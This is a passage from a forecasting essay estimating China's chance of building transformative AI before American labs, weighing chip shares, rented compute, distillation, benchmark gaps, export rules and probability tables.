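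This last step is weaker than it looks. If a thousandfold increase in researchers gives a 25-fold speed-up, and every doubling multiplies the pace by the same factor, then twice as many researchers raise the pace by a factor of about 1.4, and four times as many by about 1.9. A lab that worked nearly twice as fast could overcome a lead of several months within a year. The better reply is that nobody has shown that China has such an advantage.

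China's government also may not be trying to be first. Brookings, the Washington think tank, argues that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry prioritize efficient models and wide adoption of AI, although DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. Planned spending is consistent with this view. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

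AI Futures Project expects rapid acceleration in 2027 and 2028, but concedes that China will be in a strong position if the acceleration doesn't come until the 2030s. It thinks China could make large numbers of advanced chips by the early 2030s, or by the late 2030s if the United States enforces its controls well and extends them to chip-making equipment.

### China's share of the chips

Epoch AI's figure for China is much lower than 15%. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70%.

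Part of the difference comes from the dates, since the 15% is for 2024 and Epoch AI finds that China's share has been falling. The rest comes from what each estimate counts. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, while AI Futures Project allows for smuggling.

Smuggling alone can't close China's gap in computing power. Google's five million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world total, so the total is about 20 million. Raising China's share from 5% to 15% would take about two million more. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though the figure is very uncertain.

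Renting chips is a bigger channel, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data on suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

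ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad.

By these newer figures, if China had pooled every chip its companies owned at the end of 2025, the project would have had about a million H100-equivalents, roughly what Meta used and well below OpenAI's 1.74 million. This strengthens the American case on compute. But Chinese labs have stayed about as close as AI Futures Project expected, with a far smaller share of the chips, which is evidence against the view that compute decides everything.

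### The case for China

People who think China could win point to that fact first. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), written after Z.ai released another strong model in August, describes it as puzzling that American companies can't pull away despite their large lead in resources. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence quoted in The Business Times, credits growing expertise and Chinese researchers' skill at adapting models to Chinese hardware. He thinks this casts doubt on whether America can stay ahead for long.

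China's hardware is improving too. Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of AI compute in China, measured by rated speed, partly because official Nvidia exports had paused. In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie. Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying the chips in order to protect the domestic chip industry, which suggests that it is probably planning for a long race.

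China's weak point in making AI chips is memory. The chips need a very fast kind, and only about 16% of Huawei's 2026 AI chips used Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours. The rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. The United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, counting the chips American companies design and have made abroad.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and cheap power makes it more worthwhile to run less efficient chips. Zilan Qian, a researcher who studies Chinese AI, replies that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity and that power cannot replace missing chips and memory (Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). She is right about the next few years. But if China solves its chip problem in the 2030s, it will have the electricity to run those chips,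 while American labs may be waiting for power stations.

The evidence on talent is mixed. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and more of them now stay to work there. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, reports from Stanford University's annual AI Index that China produces 41% of the top AI papers. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports from the same index that very few technical experts now move to the United States. Yet Qian cites research in which 87 of 100 Chinese-born researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025. She also writes that Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American labs, and that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

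The two sets of facts are compatible because the people already in America are staying while fewer new ones are coming. Those already there matter most if transformative AI arrives soon, but newcomers matter more if it takes fifteen years.

China also has several strong labs. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, stresses that a growing number of developers now match DeepSeek's advances. This is an advantage in a country forecast, because success by any Chinese lab counts as success for China.

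### Kimi K3.1 Pro and open models

The best recent evidence for China's chances is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 found that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that the gap with the US had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

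Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 24 October. It has three trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and can take in a million tokens at once. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% (The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On the broader Artificial Analysis index, it scored 47 in November, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. A forecaster should give the index more weight, because Moonshot chose to report a test on which its model does well.

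Moonshot deliberately limited the model's cybersecurity ability by removing data about cyberattacks from its training material. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on the company's own cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for a version without these precautions. Comparisons based on cybersecurity will therefore understate what Moonshot can do.

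Chinese models are also cheap. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which seven models built the same website for an imaginary coffee shop. The site cost $11.91 to build with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Fable 5, and most of the sites worked fully. Low prices have attracted customers such as Airbnb and DoorDash, but Chinese labs don't yet earn enough to buy as many chips as American labs. Moonshot's annualized revenue passed $1 billion in August, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

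### Learning from American models

Chinese labs have made up for some of the chips they lack by distilling American models. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress came from distillation.

IFP has tried to measure how much distillation helps the Chinese labs. It calculates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should put the American labs about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have grown with compute. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts the American lead by about 6.5 months, as much as two doublings of the Chinese labs' chips would. The evidence for this estimate is thin, and comes partly from experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

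ChinaTalk estimates that the true benefit of following is a little larger, because a follower can also wait for training data to get cheaper and for others to find out which methods work. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States now, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese labs couldn't follow American ones.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, make a useful distinction here. They separate what Chinese labs get from their own chips, people and data from what they get from America, which includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help of American models. A forecast of who will be first should give the home-grown part extra weight, since copying can bring a lab close to the leader but not past it.

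Chinese labs may soon get less help from American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the gap between American and Chinese labs should widen during 2027. If they hold and the gap doesn't widen, that would be good evidence that Chinese labs needed less help than IFP thinks.

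### How many months behind

Published estimates of the gap run from a few weeks to more than a year, mainly because they measure different things.

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's general index of capabilities from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. By mid-December 2025, the best Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, eight months earlier. Individual models' scores are imprecise, though, and the uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max was more than 13 points wide, equivalent to nearly eleven months of progress at 15 points a year.

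The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, runs its own tests. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ_i (theta) and each task j a difficulty δ_j (delta), and the chance of success is

P(i solves j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j))).

This is Arena's formula with a task in place of the second model. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. If GPT-5.5 had an 80% chance of solving some task, V4 Pro would have about a 22% chance. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

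DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. On three school mathematics contests, DeepSeek's model came within three points of GPT-5.5, but both scored at least 96% on each, which left little room for a difference to show. CAISI's PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in another language, is unpublished, so labs can't train for it. DeepSeek's model scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's figure is more believable than DeepSeek's because CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, although it belongs to a government with a stake in the answer.

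The gap was smaller by June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cybersecurity about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the best open models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) did not confirm Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks". It found Kimi K3 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the newest frontier models.

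Estimates of the gap in percentages are less useful. In March 2026, the AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, based on Arena scores of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's best model (The Next Web, 2026). This percentage is meaningless because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any of the predicted votes. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

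The 3% gap that Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October came from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. On the Artificial Analysis index that month, the DeepSeek model scored 32 and Anthropic's best scored 58. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

All the estimates in months are based on release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models privately for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

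A forecaster can see how much the disagreement matters by putting each figure into the lead formula, with the best American lab and the best Chinese lab as the two contenders and σ kept at four months. The table gives the resulting chance that the Chinese lab builds transformative AI first.

| Gap today | Basis | 1 year away | 4 years away | 9 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" | 40% | 45% | 47% |
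| 4 months | CAISI on GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity | 16% | 31% | 37% |
| 7 months | Epoch AI's average | 4% | 19% | 28% |
| 9 months | Epoch AI's average plus ChinaTalk's two months | 1% | 13% | 23% |
| 13 months | ChinaTalk, if China couldn't follow America | under 1% | 5% | 14% |

The dispute over the gap between American and Chinese labs matters much more if transformative AI is near than if it is far off. The formula assumes that neither country's labs improve faster on average, so it leaves out America's advantage in chips and China's possible advantages in the 2030s.

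### The November rule on renting chips

American export rules already covered chip sales to Chinese companies outside China. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that issues export licences, confirmed in May that exporters need a licence for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The main gap was that Chinese companies could rent chips owned by others.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

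Early signs suggest that the rule is hurting Chinese labs. Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases, and data centres in Asia have spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article says that the rule and the new defences against distillation could together widen the gap to nine months. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses its rented chips completely.

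In the toy race, if such a rule halved every Chinese contender's odds against the non-Chinese contenders, China's probability of winning would fall from 11.1% to 5.9%, and D's from 7.9% to 4.2%. A change of this size is justified only if the forecaster expects strict enforcement. American policy loosened in January, tightened in November and could loosen again.

The rule may also help China later. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, and every lab that does the same gives Huawei a customer and a reason to improve. A forecaster could reasonably lower China's chance of being first if the race is short, and leave it unchanged or raise it slightly if the race is long.

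### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, when it expects transformative AI to have arrived. In one, the United States tightens export controls, disrupts distillation and speeds up the use of AI in democracies. Democratic countries then lead by one to two years, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028*. In the other, the loopholes in export controls stay open and China remains close to the frontier. Anthropic says China is close now because of Chinese talent, these loopholes and distillation.

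If both scenarios are realistic, the policy could greatly affect the Chinese lab's chance of being first. With two years to go, the lead formula gives the lab a 2% chance if it is 12 months behind and a 24% chance if it is four months behind, which is one reading of "close".

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument. Its Chinese rivals sell similar work for a fraction of its price, and the measures it wants would raise their costs. It also needs more chips, and any that don't go to China are likely to go to American buyers. Its analysis may still be right, and IFP's figures broadly support it. But Anthropic gives no probabilities for its scenarios, and the lead of one to two years it describes is longer than those Epoch AI has measured, except for brief periods. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a commercial interest on the other side. He has called China "just nanoseconds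 behind" and wants to sell it more chips.

### Third countries

Hardly any probability belongs outside the United States and China if Google DeepMind counts as American, as it does under the headquarters rule. If it counted as British, Britain would get most of Alphabet's 33% on Metaculus, a larger share than China could have.

Europe's best lab, the French company Mistral, is far behind the leaders. Its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, about 12 points below o3. AI Futures Project estimated that the world outside America and China had 10% of advanced chips in 2024, and some of those serve American or Chinese customers. A new lab such as Ineffable Intelligence in Britain could still find a better method, so a 1–2% chance that a lab outside America and China builds transformative AI first seems more reasonable than zero.

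Other countries have much more influence as suppliers than as developers of AI. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the best chips, and Taiwan makes the chips. When Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

### China's chance now and later

Nearly every argument about China depends on the date, since chips hold it back now and its advantages in power, people and factories would take years to pay off. A forecaster can therefore estimate China's chance separately for early and late arrival and then average. Suppose she gives China 5% if transformative AI arrives before 2030 and 25% if it arrives later, and thinks early arrival has a 60% chance. Her overall figure is

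0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13%.

The figures are invented, but the seven-month row of the gap table has a similar pattern, with 4% at one year and 28% at nine years. Ten of China's 13 percentage points come from late arrival, so if China wins, the chance that it won a long race is about 77%.

The table shows what would move the total. Each row changes one figure and leaves the others alone.

| What changes | New figure | China overall |
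|---|---|---|
| Early arrival looks more likely | 80% chance before 2030 | 9% |
| Early arrival looks less likely | 40% chance before 2030 | 17% |
| Rented chips and distillation both stop | 2% if early | 11% |
| China pools its chips in one national project | 10% if early | 16% |
| China makes enough advanced chips and memory itself | 40% if late | 19% |

Some people doubt that China's chances improve with time. *China-AI forecasts*, a 2024 essay, argues that China is unlikely to compete seriously without political reform, because most middle-income countries never become rich. Excluding oil producers and very small states, it counts 53 rich countries and territories, of which only Singapore and Hong Kong aren't democracies. One reader replied that China's coastal provinces, with 480 million people, are already close to rich-country incomes and produce most of its technology. The reply has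 held up better, since Chinese models have trailed the frontier by only about seven months on average while China was still a middle-income country. The essay is still a reason to hesitate before putting China's chance of being first much above 25% if transformative AI arrives late.

If 2030 begins and nobody has built transformative AI, the forecaster can rule out an early arrival. Her probability that China will be first should then rise from 13% to 25%, even if no Chinese lab has done anything unexpected.
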